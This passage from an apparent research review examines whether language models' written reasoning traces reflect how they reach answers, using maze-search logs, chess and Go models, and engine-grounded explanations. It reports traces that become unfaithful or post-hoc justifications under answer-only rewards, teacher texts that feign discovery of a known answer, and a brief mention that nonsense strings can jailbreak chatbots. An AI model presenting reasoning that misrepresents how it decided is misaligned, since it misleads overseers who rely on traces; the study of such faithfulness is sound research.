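| `create 0 1 c0 c3`, `close 0 1 c0 c3` | Starts at S, which is three steps from the goal |
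| `create 0 2 c1 c2`, `create 0 0 c1 c4` | Adds the cells above and below S, where f is 3 and 5 |
| `close 0 2 c1 c2`, `create 1 2 c2 c1` | Explores from the cell with the lower f |
| `close 1 2 c2 c1`, `create 2 2 c3 c0` | Explores from the next cell and reaches the goal |
| `close 2 2 c3 c0` | Closes the goal, which ends the search |

The plan is to move up once, then right twice. During training, a model processes the maze, log and plan as one text. After training, it gets only the maze and generates its own log and plan.

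The checker replays the model's log line by line. It would reject `create 1 1 c1 c2` because that cell is a wall, and it would reject closing a cell that isn't on the open list. The log must also reach the goal and lead to the plan the model gives. A single error makes the whole trace invalid. But the checker doesn't require the model to explore from the cell with the lowest f, so a valid trace may still be an inefficient search.

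### Valid traces and correct plans

Valmeekam and colleagues trained networks with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One network was trained only on mazes without loops, and another on mazes with randomly placed walls. They tested each network on five kinds of maze, with 1,000 mazes of each kind. The table pools the results for all five kinds. Its counts are approximate because they are calculated from the reported percentages.

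| Mazes in training | Plan | Valid trace | Invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Correct | 2,086 | 85 |
| Without loops | Wrong | 44 | 2,785 |
| Random walls | Correct | 1,933 | 303 |
| Random walls | Wrong | 53 | 2,711 |

For these two networks, a correct plan is strong evidence of a valid trace. About 96% of the first network's correct plans and 86% of the second's came with a valid trace, compared with 2% of their wrong plans. The gap is partly due to how validity is defined, since the checker rejects any trace that leads to a different plan from the one given. But even if traces with only that fault counted as valid, at most about 16% of the wrong plans would have a valid trace.

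Valmeekam and colleagues conclude the opposite, arguing that if validity reliably predicted correctness, every correct plan would have a valid trace. This standard is very strict, but a second experiment supports their conclusion better. They trained a network on mazes for which A* produces logs of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, then tested it on harder mazes.

| Length of the A* log, in tokens | Correct plans | Valid traces among correct plans |
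|---|---|---|
| 1,000–3,500 | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

On the hardest mazes, almost half of the correct plans came after an invalid reasoning trace. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of valid reasoning when the problem is harder than those in training.

A longer trace does not always mean a harder problem. The network trained on mazes without loops wrote longer traces when A* did on similar mazes (rank correlation 0.98), but on mazes with random walls the correlation was 0.02. The researchers also gave a network 100 trivial grids with open space between start and goal. It solved only five and often kept writing until it reached its length limit.

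### Logs from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the logs among the training mazes to test whether the logs' content mattered. Each example still paired a maze with its correct plan, but the log between them came from a search of a different maze. The table gives the percentage of correct plans on three of the five kinds of maze.

| Mazes in training | Logs in training | Without loops | Cave-like | Random walls |
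|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The networks trained on swapped logs never wrote a valid trace, yet they mostly did as well as the others or better. Repeating the random-wall runs with different starting weights gave the same pattern. When the researchers swapped only some of the logs, accuracy dropped, then recovered as the share of swapped logs approached 100%. They suggest that consistent training text matters more than correct text.

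Why would a log from the wrong maze help at all? The researchers speculate that a trace works as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, some added text A makes a correct solution more likely:

P(the model solves T given T + A) > P(the model solves T given T alone).

This inequality does not require A to mean anything to a reader. For example, strings of apparent nonsense can make a chatbot break its safety rules.

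The experiment shows that a network can benefit from a log that contains no directions through its maze, but not that a network trained on correct logs ignores them. The network trained on swapped logs had to learn to find the path without them, because they never described the right maze, whereas a network trained on correct logs could learn to read the path from the log. Altering a correct log partway through, as in the corruption tests on written reasoning, would show whether the network's plan depends on the log.

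### What a reward for correct answers does to traces

The researchers then trained the same networks further with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same maze.

The network trained on correct logs from mazes without loops raised its share of correct plans on such mazes from 79.9% to 89.6%, and 97% to 98% of those plans still had valid traces. The network trained on mazes with random walls raised its share of correct plans across all five kinds of maze from about 45% to 68%, but the share of those plans with a valid trace fell from 86% to 48%. Its correct plans with invalid traces rose from about 300 to almost 1,800 out of 5,000 attempts. The most common new error was closing a cell not on the open list.

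After GRPO, a network trained on swapped logs solved 99.5% of mazes without loops but still produced no valid logs. Rewarding correct plans therefore didn't fix invalid reasoning, and it didn't reliably preserve valid reasoning either. This makes sense if a plan can be correct despite errors in the log, because such an attempt gets the same reward as a flawless one.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) states the same conclusion in its title. To test whether reasoning is verifiable, it gives a second model the question and the reasoning and asks it to predict the answer. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for models first fine-tuned on faulty mathematics. Its training examples include wrong steps followed by the right answer and right steps followed by a wrong answer, so it can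 separate the effects of wrong steps from those of wrong answers. The study fine-tunes 361 models, varying the kind, position and frequency of the errors.

### The dispute over reading traces as thinking

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call on researchers to stop treating traces as thinking. They accept that traces help models reach correct answers and can sometimes make sense to a reader. But a model trained on human writing will tend to produce text that resembles human reasoning, however it reaches its answers, so they think the resemblance may be a "fortuitous coincidence". Their argument covers only raw traces, not explanations written afterwards or requests that a model sends to outside tools, which must be in a form the tools can process.

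The researchers' practical worry is that a model's reasoning trace can create false trust. In one of their group's studies, people who couldn't check an answer themselves were more likely to accept a wrong one if they also saw the trace or a summary of it. The researchers recommend checking the solution itself with a separate program. For a chess move, that program could be an engine.

The maze networks were small and were trained only on mazes, so the results might not hold for general language models. To test this, Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned one such model, Qwen3-8B, on 50,000 mazes without loops, with the logs written as English sentences. The table gives the percentage of correct plans.

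| Training text | Same kind of maze | Without loops, long corridors | Cave-like | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct logs and plans | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped logs and plans | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

The researchers think these preliminary results suggest that their findings extend to pretrained models, because the model trained on swapped logs did far better than the original model, which solved 1.3% of the mazes in the first column. But training on plans alone did as well or better on three of the four kinds of maze, so the swapped logs contributed little or nothing. Correct logs clearly helped with long corridors, and every correct plan in the first two columns followed a valid trace. The most surprising result from the small networks, that irrelevant logs help, did not recur in the pretrained model. Answers and traces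 were again less closely linked on the cave-like mazes, where only a third of the correct plans had valid traces.

Another objection is that a log of cells is nothing like ordinary reasoning. Results on more natural tasks are mixed. Kambhampati and colleagues cite their group's work on question answering, in which models fine-tuned on incorrect intermediate steps and correct answers outperformed models fine-tuned on correct steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found the reverse on school mathematics. On problems that needed more steps, models trained on correct traces did far better than models trained on swapped or heavily shuffled traces. Even so, correct answers often came with invalid traces. These results suggest that a trace can be useful computation without being a correct derivation, a distinction the paper itself draws.

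The third objection is that large models may depend on their written reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues note that a network has a fixed number of layers, so it takes a fixed number of sequential steps to produce each token. A search may need more steps as the problem grows. A model can continue for as long as the problem requires by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. In an idealized setting, a network that writes t tokens can imitate any computation of t steps. Nwadike and colleagues add that, for anyone without access to a model's activations, the written reasoning is the most practical evidence of how it solves a problem.

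Kambhampati and colleagues reply that no theory connects the meaning of the tokens to the solution. All tokens change the probabilities of what follows, whether or not they mean anything. This is a fair answer to the theoretical argument, since a computation could use the written text in a way unrelated to its ordinary meaning. It is less convincing against the corruption tests. After Lanham and colleagues altered a percentage in a trace, the model calculated with the new one, so it was using the number's meaning. Researchers need such tests for each kind of task, because neither a right answer nor a sensible-looking trace shows that the model used what the trace says.

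### Best moves and lines of play in chess

Dionisopoulos and colleagues compared two ways of preparing a chess model for reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B mainly on single best moves and another mainly on lines of play with the resulting change in score. The training data for each copy totaled 60 million tokens, including smaller amounts of other chess data. They then trained both copies with reinforcement learning on about 16,000 problems, rewarding only the answers. The tasks were to find the best move, pick the best or worst of five moves, or list all the legal moves of one piece.

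The table shows each model after fine-tuning and then after reinforcement learning.

| Measure | Trained on best moves | Trained on lines |
|---|---|---|
| Legal answers when asked for a move | 55% → 98% | 52% → 93% |
| Average rank of the legal answers, from 0 to 1 | 0.62 → 0.82 | 0.60 → 0.75 |
| Legal moves among those named in the trace | 48% → 83% | 48% → 88% |
| Judged quality of the reasoning, from 1 to 10 | 5.0 → 2.2 | 4.9 → 5.1 |

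Both models learned to play much better and name fewer illegal moves, but the judge rated the reasoning of the model trained on best moves much worse than before. A check of the moves named in its traces would have shown only an improvement.

The researchers print one of this model's traces. It mentions moving the king to f2, then the need for care with the king's safety, and then "One option could be activating our rooks," without naming a rook move. A second, almost empty block of reasoning follows, and then the answer, b2b3, a pawn move. The trace never mentions a pawn. It also contains very little that could be false, because it names only one possible move. The share of legal moves can rise when traces become vaguer as well as when they become more accurate.

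The quality score is the average of three ratings by gpt-oss-120b: how effective the reasoning is, how efficient it is, and how well it agrees with the final answer. The pawn example received a 1 for agreement. The average fell from 5.0 to 2.2, so the three ratings fell by a total of 8.4 points. That is almost the whole range of a single rating, so more than one probably fell.

The judge did not check facts, so the original Qwen2.5-7B scored 6.3 even though only 12% of the moves it named were legal. Two of the researchers also rated samples of traces without knowing which model had written them.

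| Rating | Correlation with the first expert (96 traces) | Correlation with the second expert (73 traces) |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Efficiency | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Agreement with the answer | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Sum of the three | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The judge matched the experts best on agreement with the answer. The correlations are too low for a single trace's score to be reliable, but averages over 400 traces are more dependable, and a drop of 2.8 points is large.

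Dionisopoulos and colleagues offer a possible explanation. A line of play shows how the position changes after each move and what the result is worth, so a model trained on lines may learn to work through a position in its trace, whereas a model trained on single best moves learns to go straight from position to move. Reinforcement learning then strengthens this skill, and the trace becomes an attempt to justify a move that the model has "already decided", or is unrelated to it. If so, deleting the trace should rarely change the move of the model trained on best moves, but should often change the move of the model trained on lines. The researchers didn't test this.

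In their smaller experiments, however, they fine-tuned nine models on 15 million tokens each, with different mixtures of data, and the judged quality of the reasoning fell during reinforcement learning in all nine. It fell from 4.2 to 2.4 for the model trained only on lines of play, and from 4.6 to 2.1 for the model trained only on best moves. Training on lines therefore did not keep the average score from falling at this scale, although it may have kept the agreement component from falling. The best model overall learned from best moves first and lines second. After reinforcement learning, 90% of the moves it named were legal and its reasoning scored 4.8, so strong play did not require worse reasoning.

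The moves named in the traces were legal more often after training, even though the reward ignored the traces. If the traces had improved because the answers depended on them, the improvement should have been much smaller in the model whose traces had little to do with its answers. It was nearly as large, so better general knowledge of legal moves is a more likely cause. This fits the result of one of the small runs, in which a model that practiced only finding moves learned to give safe, pointless ones, such as pushing a pawn at the edge of the board. The share of legal moves in its traces rose from 33% to 76%, while the average rank of its legal answers fell from 0.63 to 0.52.

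A model can learn the form of correct reasoning without learning to reason correctly, as with the maze logs. Another small run trained a model on English descriptions of real chess searches. A program explored several lines with Stockfish and described the search, so the text contained no invented facts. After reinforcement learning, only 45% of the moves the model named were legal, the lowest share of the nine. In a separate test, a smaller model trained on the same text learned to predict 71% of its tokens with near certainty, but these were mostly stock phrases rather than the moves and scores.

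Accurate traces early in training may still help predict later performance. Models whose traces named more legal moves and were judged to be of higher quality after fine-tuning tended to perform better after reinforcement learning. This correlation comes from a small number of models trained on different data, so the accurate traces may not have caused the better results.

### Reasoning written only in moves

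Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters without using any prose, first on records of human games and then on synthetic traces. To make a trace, they sampled several continuations of a puzzle from a pretrained model, merged those that began with the same moves into a tree, and wrote out the branches one after another. The model learned to write such a tree and then choose the best line. In reinforcement learning, it received a reward of 1 if it played every move of the solution correctly and 0 otherwise.

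In the two models whose traces the researchers analyzed, the moves proposed for both the solver and the opponent improved. The models also became more likely to include the right move in the trace and to choose the best candidate they had considered. Unlike in the random-wall mazes, rewarding only the answers improved the content of the traces here.

One reason may be that the final line in the training examples was always a branch of the tree, so better branches led directly to better answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the correct maze logs also contained the path. But a maze log is valid only if it has no errors, while a tree of moves can gradually improve and still contain some.

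The trees grew wider rather than deeper, and the models still did poorly on continuations of more than five moves. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes strengthened a wrong first choice. The traces also contain no claims about forks, plans or threats, so the results don't show whether the same reward would make an explanation in words more accurate.

### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

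If rewarding correct answers leaves false steps in place, an obvious remedy is to reward good steps too. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for logic problems, where a program can check explicit inferences. It reports average improvements over strong alternatives of 6.39% for Qwen3 and 5.00% for Llama-3.1 across six benchmarks. These figures measure only benchmark performance, but they suggest that checking the steps need not reduce the number of correct answers.

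Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, reward reasoning that helps another model. A planner writes the reasoning, and an executor, which training leaves unchanged, reads the problem and the reasoning and produces the answer. The planner's reward is

R = 0.5 × V + 0.5 × q × (p − p₀).

V is 1 if the executor's answer is correct and 0 if not, and q is a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the reasoning. The executor's success rate is p with the reasoning and p₀ without it, each usually estimated from three attempts.

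Suppose the executor solves a problem in one of three attempts without the reasoning and in two of three with it, and the reasoning's quality score, q, is 0.9. If the executor's answer is correct, the reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.65. If the reasoning instead lowered the success rate by the same amount, the second term would subtract 0.15. With a quality score of 0.3, it would subtract only 0.05, so the reward penalizes harmful reasoning more when its quality score is higher.

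With Qwen2.5-7B as the planner, this reward raised the success rate on programming tasks to 54.9%, compared with 52.3% for a reward based only on answers. In mathematics, the figures were 69.2% and 64.7%. Gains for two other models ranged from 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points. When the researchers rewarded reasoning that a judge rated highly, without measuring whether it helped the model that read it, success on programming tasks fell to 51.6%, slightly below the result for answers alone.

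Han and colleagues didn't measure whether the reasoning steps became more accurate. The quality score comes from a model trained on a language model's ratings of good traces and of copies with deliberate mistakes, such as a wrong calculation or a missing case. The scoring model can therefore miss errors, as other language-model judges do. In chess, a rules library could check many of the claims directly and provide a more reliable quality score.

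The rest of the formula would also need to change, because the answer itself helps an executor more than any other reasoning does. A chess planner could earn a large reward by writing "Play Re8" and one trivially true sentence about the board. Masking the move before the executor reads the text, as Parfenova did for her decoders, would remove the easiest way to earn the reward like this.

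## Explanations built on a game engine's analysis

In the example endgame, a chess engine returns the move Re8 and identifies it as mate, without explaining why. A language model can write the explanation, but it may get the position wrong, for example by describing a knight on e8 instead of a rook. Researchers have therefore tried giving language models the engine's analysis, and even simple access to chess tools makes explanations more accurate. But when one system picks the move and another explains it, the reasons in the explanation may not be the ones that determined the choice.

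### From forum comments to concepts

Attempts to build explanations on a game engine's analysis are older than today's chatbots. Jhamtani and colleagues trained a small network on comments from a chess forum in 2018, and Zang and colleagues added a neural chess engine to such a system in 2019. In 2022, Lee and colleagues combined a language model with a conventional engine. These systems comment on a given move, usually one a person played, so a comment such as "White sets a trap" is a guess about that person's intentions. An engine can't confirm that guess because it evaluates the move, not the player's plan.

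The concept-guided commentary of Kim, Goh and colleagues uses a chess network's internal activations as well as an engine's output. It starts from positions in which a concept such as king safety is especially strong or weak, according to an older version of Stockfish that scored such concepts separately. The researchers ran a neural chess network, Leela Chess Zero, on these positions and trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart from Leela's activations. If w is the list of weights the classifier learned and h is the list of activations for a position, a move changes the concept's score by

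change = w · h(after) − w · h(before).

GPT-4o's prompt includes the engine's evaluation and the concepts that matter most for the move. Adding the concepts made GPT-4o's comments about as correct as the human ones, according to the players' ratings.

Stockfish defines the concept in such a comment, Leela's activations determine which concepts the prompt lists, and GPT-4o writes the sentence. This doesn't establish that Leela would choose the move for king safety, because the classifier, like any probe, detects information in the network without showing that the network uses it. The comment can still be a good account of what the move does to the position, which is what readers of commentary usually want.

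### Analysis written with the answer in hand

Concept-guided commentary needs a chess network every time it explains a move. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* describes a method that uses the engine only to prepare the training. This method produced C1, a model with 4 billion parameters that solves chess puzzles and explains its solutions.

A larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, acts as the teacher and writes the training texts. For each puzzle, it receives the position, the solution, Stockfish's principal variation, the puzzle's difficulty rating and labels for its themes. For the example endgame, these inputs would include e1e8 and "back-rank mate". The researchers prompt the teacher to write four to ten sentences of analysis that arrive at the solution, without mentioning the engine's scores, the themes or that it had the answer. They call this Feigned Discovery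 Prompting, and they want it to teach the student model how to find a move, not just how to justify one.

Fine-tuning on about 39,600 of these texts raised the student's accuracy on 900 test puzzles from nearly zero to 40.9%. Reinforcement learning with a reward for the right move then raised it to 48.1%. The teacher, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 40.8% when it didn't have the answers, and GPT-5 solved 76.7%. The pretense seems to help, because in smaller runs with 8,000 texts, the student solved 20.1% of the puzzles after training on texts from the full prompt, and 16.3% when the researchers left out the feigned discovery.

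These figures count correct moves and don't measure whether the explanations are true. The researchers describe the training texts as verifiably correct, but Stockfish's analysis covers only the moves, so a teacher given the right line could still call a rook check a fork. Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol grade explanations by five models. C1's explanations scored lowest for sound use of chess concepts, at 2.16 out of 5, although they got 4.94 for fluency. C1 also lost all 32 of its full games in that study, so it may explain puzzles better than ordinary positions.

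Every training text is false as an account of how the teacher found the move, because the teacher was given it. The student isn't given the solution and writes its analysis before its answer, so the analysis could be part of how it reaches the move. But it learns from texts written by a teacher that already knew the answer and could go directly to it, without trying the wrong moves that a person solving a puzzle would try. A student that learns this style may choose a move in its first sentence and spend the rest defending it. Cutting C1's analysis short after each sentence and asking for the move, as Lanham and colleagues did with another model, would show how early the choice is fixed. The researchers don't report such a test.

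Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 51% to 65% on the easiest of four levels of puzzles but lowered it from 26% to 22% on the hardest. The researchers suggest that the written reasoning may not capture the real logic of hard puzzles. But the drop is only four puzzles out of 100, so it could easily be chance.

### A chess network inside a language model

QUEEN, the model that Bhaskar and colleagues built, stays connected to a chess network while it generates text. The chess network, a version of Leela with 240 million parameters, plays at a near-superhuman level without any search. It computes a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion parameters and little or no chess training, generates the text.

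The researchers added 16 connecting layers between the two. In each of them, the language model's activations d look up information in Leela's activations e:

d′ = d + tanh(α) × attention(d, e).

The attention step lets the model draw on whichever squares are relevant to the next word. The number α starts at zero, so the connection has no effect at first, and training gradually strengthens it. QUEEN's text prompt doesn't describe the board, so the model must get all its information about the position through these layers.

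SmolLM3 can't use Leela's activations until the layers connecting the two models are trained. The researchers trained these layers on questions with answers generated by a program, and left both models unchanged. The training had four stages, illustrated here with the example endgame.

| Stage | Example question | Answer | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current board | What is on a2? | A black rook | 99.97% |
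| Current moves | Which checks can White give? | Re8 | 98.97% |
| Future board | After Re7, what is on the seventh row? | A white rook and three black pawns | 99.97% |
| Future moves | After Re7, which checks can Black give? | Ra1 | 96.07% |

In the last two stages, the question could include up to eight moves. None of the question types asks about forks, pins or plans.

### Turning a search into an explanation

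At this point the model could answer questions but had never written an explanation. Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 8,400 explanations by GPT-5.6-Sol, which gave it fluent prose and a rating of 1782. They then trained it in seven rounds on improved versions of its own explanations. Each round had five steps:

1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves.
2. It explains the position that follows each of these moves.
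3. If one of the new explanations recommends a mistake, the process starts again from that position.
4. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three explanations into one explanation of the original position.
5. The researchers find the first move at which the new line of play differs from the model's original line. They discard the new explanation if Stockfish rates its move lower, and train the model on the explanations that remain.

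In the example endgame, an explanation of the position after Re7 should begin with Black's check on a1. The merged explanation can then give that check as the reason not to play Re7, even if the check was missing from the model's first explanation of the endgame.

The procedure imitates a standard way to calculate the value of a position, which is worth as much to the player whose turn it is as the best position that player can reach:

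V(position) = max over moves m of [−V(position after m)].

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and what is good for the opponent is bad for the player. QUEEN's training passes the explanations back from the later positions to the earlier one, along with the values.

QUEEN's rating rose to 2697 over the seven rounds, with one dip in the fifth. GPT-5.6-Sol, which had written the starting explanations on a lower setting, is rated 2071, but its explanations scored higher than QUEEN's for use of chess concepts (3.61 against 2.76). Both models scored 3.51 for the moves and variations they discussed, so by these scores QUEEN's explanations were less accurate in what they said about the moves.

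This may be because Stockfish checks the moves in every round of training, but nothing checks the explanations. Qwen3.8-27B is told not to repair the explanations it merges, so a false statement about a fork can survive from one round to the next. The researchers acknowledge this risk. In one of the paper's sample explanations, QUEEN writes that Black's knight on f8 is still on its starting square, but Black's knights start on b8 and g8. A short program could catch such errors, and step 5 could be extended to discard the explanations that contain them.

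The merged explanations also don't describe how the training procedure chose the move. Each of the three later explanations ends with a numerical evaluation, and Qwen3.8-27B must recommend the move with the lowest evaluation for the opponent, even if the text makes another move sound better. The finished QUEEN doesn't run this search. In the sample explanation, it announces its move before it discusses any alternative, so the written comparison can't have led to that announcement.

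### What QUEEN needs from Leela

Bhaskar and colleagues removed parts of the design one at a time to see which ones matter, and tested the model before the seven rounds of self-training.

| Version | Rating | Sound first moves in puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Without Leela | 514 | 9.7% |
| Without the questions | 514 | 1.3% |

C1 lost every game, which gave it a rating of 514. The version without Leela received a written list of the pieces and their squares, which contains the same facts about the position. Leela therefore contributes knowledge of chess, not just the locations of the pieces.

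In another experiment, a program wrote the starting explanations instead of GPT-5.6-Sol. The program searched for good moves with Stockfish's neural network, then described them using features from Stockfish's older, handwritten evaluation, such as mobility and pawn structure. After three rounds of self-training, this version was rated 2497, while QUEEN was rated 2346 at the same stage. The researchers conclude that a model can learn to write high-quality explanations without examples from a leading language model. However, they report only how well this version plays and don't report how accurate its explanations are.

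That would be worth measuring, because the program computed the features it described. Its starting explanations should therefore contain few false statements, and any loss of accuracy over the rounds would come from the merging. But even these explanations don't give the reasons for the choice of move, since the neural network scored the moves and the handwritten features supplied only the words.

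### Does QUEEN copy Leela's moves?

QUEEN could recover Leela's preferred move from the activations and then write a justification for it. Bhaskar and colleagues tested for this in 1,000 positions where at least five moves had an expected win rate within 3% of the best. QUEEN chose Leela's move in 46.2% of the positions, another of Leela's top five moves in 39.1%, and a move outside the top five in 14.7%. Because QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in more than half of the positions, the researchers conclude that it doesn't simply reproduce Leela's choices.

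The result rules out an exact copy, but an inexact copy could also produce it. If Leela gives five moves probabilities of 22%, 21%, 20%, 19% and 18%, a small error in reading them can change which move comes first. The researchers selected positions where such errors matter most. In the example endgame, where one move is checkmate, even a poor copy would probably choose the same move as Leela.

The test also needs a baseline from an unrelated engine of similar strength. QUEEN matched Leela's choice 46% of the time, more than twice the 20% expected from picking at random among five good moves. An unrelated engine might also reach 46%, because strong players tend to choose the same moves. If it reached only 25%, QUEEN's 46% would suggest a good deal of copying. Some of the disagreement may also come from Stockfish, which determined which explanations stayed in the training data and so could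 have shifted QUEEN's choices away from Leela's.

Even if QUEEN chose its move fully independently, that wouldn't show that its explanation gives the reasons for the choice. A more direct test would compare the move QUEEN gives without writing an analysis with the move it gives after writing one. If the two were nearly always the same, the written analysis would have little influence on the choice, whether or not the move was Leela's.

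### What text leaves out of an engine's knowledge

QUEEN receives Leela's activations, but most systems that combine a language model with an engine give the model the engine's results as text. Harini S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* that putting the results into text loses much of what the engine encodes. They call the resulting loss of performance "verbalization debt".

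The language model LLAMIA can consult the game engine Leela while it writes. Each time it does, it receives a short text with Leela's top moves, their probabilities and their evaluations, plus 32 extra tokens computed from Leela's activations. A control model, LLAMIA-Verb, receives only the text. Both start from Qwen3-14B and go through the same reinforcement learning, so the difference in their scores measures how much is lost when the model receives only the text.

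| Task | Measure | Text only | Text and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a human player's move | Correct moves | 45% | 53% |
| Rank puzzles by difficulty | Correlation with players' results | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Rank puzzles by interest | Correlation with users' votes | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Explain a move | Overlap with human wording (BLEU-2) | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Comment on a whole game | GPT-4o's rating, from 0 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

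When the researchers trained LLAMIA with some of the 32 tokens taken from other positions, its scores fell, so the benefit depends on what the tokens contain, not just on having more of them. The rating for whole games is weaker evidence than the size of the gap suggests, because both models trained on GPT-4o's rating as their reward. Like GCC-Eval, this rating has no separate score for truth.

The human studies address truth more directly. Twelve players rated at least 1700 compared the two models' comments on 15 positions. They preferred LLAMIA's comments in 72.2% of 180 judgments and had no preference in 10%. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave LLAMIA 4.30 for accuracy and LLAMIA-Verb 3.20. For insight, the scores were 4.20 and 2.50. Harini S I and colleagues call the two models' factual accuracy comparable and say the difference is mainly in strategic insight. But the 1.10-point gap in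 accuracy is large on this scale, so the players evidently found the text-only model worse at describing the board as well as at explaining it.

In another test, the players read a comment and then rated on a seven-point scale who was winning. In the simplest positions, their ratings matched Stockfish's about equally well with either model's comments. In the most complex ones, their ratings had a correlation with Stockfish's of 0.69 when they read LLAMIA's comments, 0.28 when they read LLAMIA-Verb's and 0.15 when they read none. The researchers consider this the clearest evidence from human players that an engine's knowledge gets lost when it is put into text.

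The test used only five positions at each level of complexity, and the result has a simpler explanation. The text given to LLAMIA-Verb already included Leela's evaluations, so the model could have told readers who was winning by repeating them. Its failure therefore can't come from a lack of words for that information. The test also measures whether a comment conveys a verdict, which a comment can do without giving a good reason.

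The comparison also covers only one kind of text. Harini S I and colleagues note that the text leaves out the probabilities of all legal moves, but a program could easily add them. Testing a longer text with these probabilities and a list of relevant concepts, like the one Kim, Goh and colleagues gave GPT-4o, would show how much of the debt remains. It is also unclear what Leela's activations contribute to judging how interesting a puzzle is. A small network trained directly on them failed at this task, with a correlation of −0.07.

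LLAMIA's comments can partly reflect its own investigation. In 40% of the commentary tasks, its main strategy was to try a hypothetical move, consult Leela about the result and compare the positions. A comment that reports such a comparison describes something LLAMIA did, although it doesn't explain why the human player made the move. The 32 tokens give LLAMIA more of the engine's knowledge, but they make it harder to trace where a statement came from because nobody can read them. A reader can only check whether a comment follows from the text produced from Leela's output.

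### Tying an explanation to a program's verdict

More information doesn't force a model to write true sentences. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, try to link a model's explanations to facts that a program can compute. In training, the model processes a problem, an explanation and a short claim, in that order, and a program supplies the correct claim. A linear classifier has to predict the claim from the average of the model's activations over the explanation, and its errors add to the total that training tries to reduce:

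L = L_text + λ₁ L_claim + λ₂ L_consistency.

L_text measures how well the model predicts the text, L_claim measures how well it predicts the claim, and L_consistency measures how well the classifier performs. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much L_claim and L_consistency count.

For Go, the claim is Black's chance of winning as estimated by KataGo, divided into ten ranges. The classifier chose the right range for 81.1% of the test positions, compared with 25.1% when the researchers left out the consistency term. But leaving out that term also left the classifier untrained, so its low score doesn't show that the activations lacked the information. A fair comparison would train a new classifier on the finished network. The explanations also came from templates that used KataGo's estimate, so the classifier may have recovered the estimate from their wording.

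An experiment with computer code shows more clearly why such a link is not enough. The model labeled properties of a program, such as its running time, and described the program in prose. The classifiers recovered the properties with 98.6% accuracy, but the prose described other programs. For a program that sorts a list, the model wrote, "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass." Much of this is due to the training data, in which the explanations were deliberately mismatched with the code. Still, increasing the weight of the consistency term by a factor of up to 10,000 didn't improve the prose. The term rewards activations from which a classifier can read the right answer, whether or not the prose is true.

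Ananthula and Kumarappan call this prose unfaithful because it refers to a different program than the labels do. This mismatch is a failure of factual accuracy. They say they did not test whether the prose reflects the computation behind the model's answer.

They recommend rewarding the text that the model generates. In a preliminary trial, they scored o4-mini's analysis of Go positions against KataGo's. The move counted for 35% of the score, the expected line for 30%, the estimates of the winning chance and the points lead together for 30%, and the format for 5%. This scoring would reward a correct line as well as a correct move, but a model could still earn full marks with false commentary.

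Some of o4-mini's commentary was badly wrong. On a board with only four stones, it described a black stone on H16 and a white one on D5. The board actually had a white stone on H4 and a black one on D15. Counted from the opposite edge, H4 becomes H16 and D15 becomes D5. In another position, it said a fight in the bottom left corner was in the top left. Both errors are consistent with the model reading the rows in the wrong direction. If so, its remarks about influence and frameworks described a position that wasn't on the board, and an engine's evaluation of the real position wouldn't have corrected them.

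### Why a move is good and why a system chose it

Re8 is a good move because Black's king has no escape. Stockfish plays it because its search scores Re8 higher than the other nineteen moves. Both statements are true, but the first explains why the move is good and the second explains why Stockfish chose it. The second would fit almost any move Stockfish plays, so a reader learns nothing about chess from it. The principal variation, the line of best play found by the search, helps with both explanations because it is part of the search's result and also an argument that a reader can check.

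A chess student needs to know why a move is good. The explanation has to be true, give reasons to prefer this move to the alternatives, and help the student in other positions. It doesn't matter to the student whether Leela's activations contain the idea of a trapped king, or whether a teacher model only pretended to discover the move. Concept-guided comments and the explanations from C1 and QUEEN can therefore help the student to the extent that their claims are correct.

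A developer who wants to know why QUEEN misplayed a position, or whether it will misplay a similar one, needs to know what determined its move. An explanation can teach correct chess without revealing this, so the developer would learn more from tests that change the position, the activations or the text. The same applies to anyone deciding whether to rely on such a system where no engine is available to check it.

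An explanation can serve both a student and a developer if it distinguishes why a move is good from where the move came from. For Re8, it could read "Stockfish supplied this move, and it works because Black's king has no escape." C1's teacher could truthfully have written such a sentence for every puzzle, but its instructions didn't allow it to say where the move came from.
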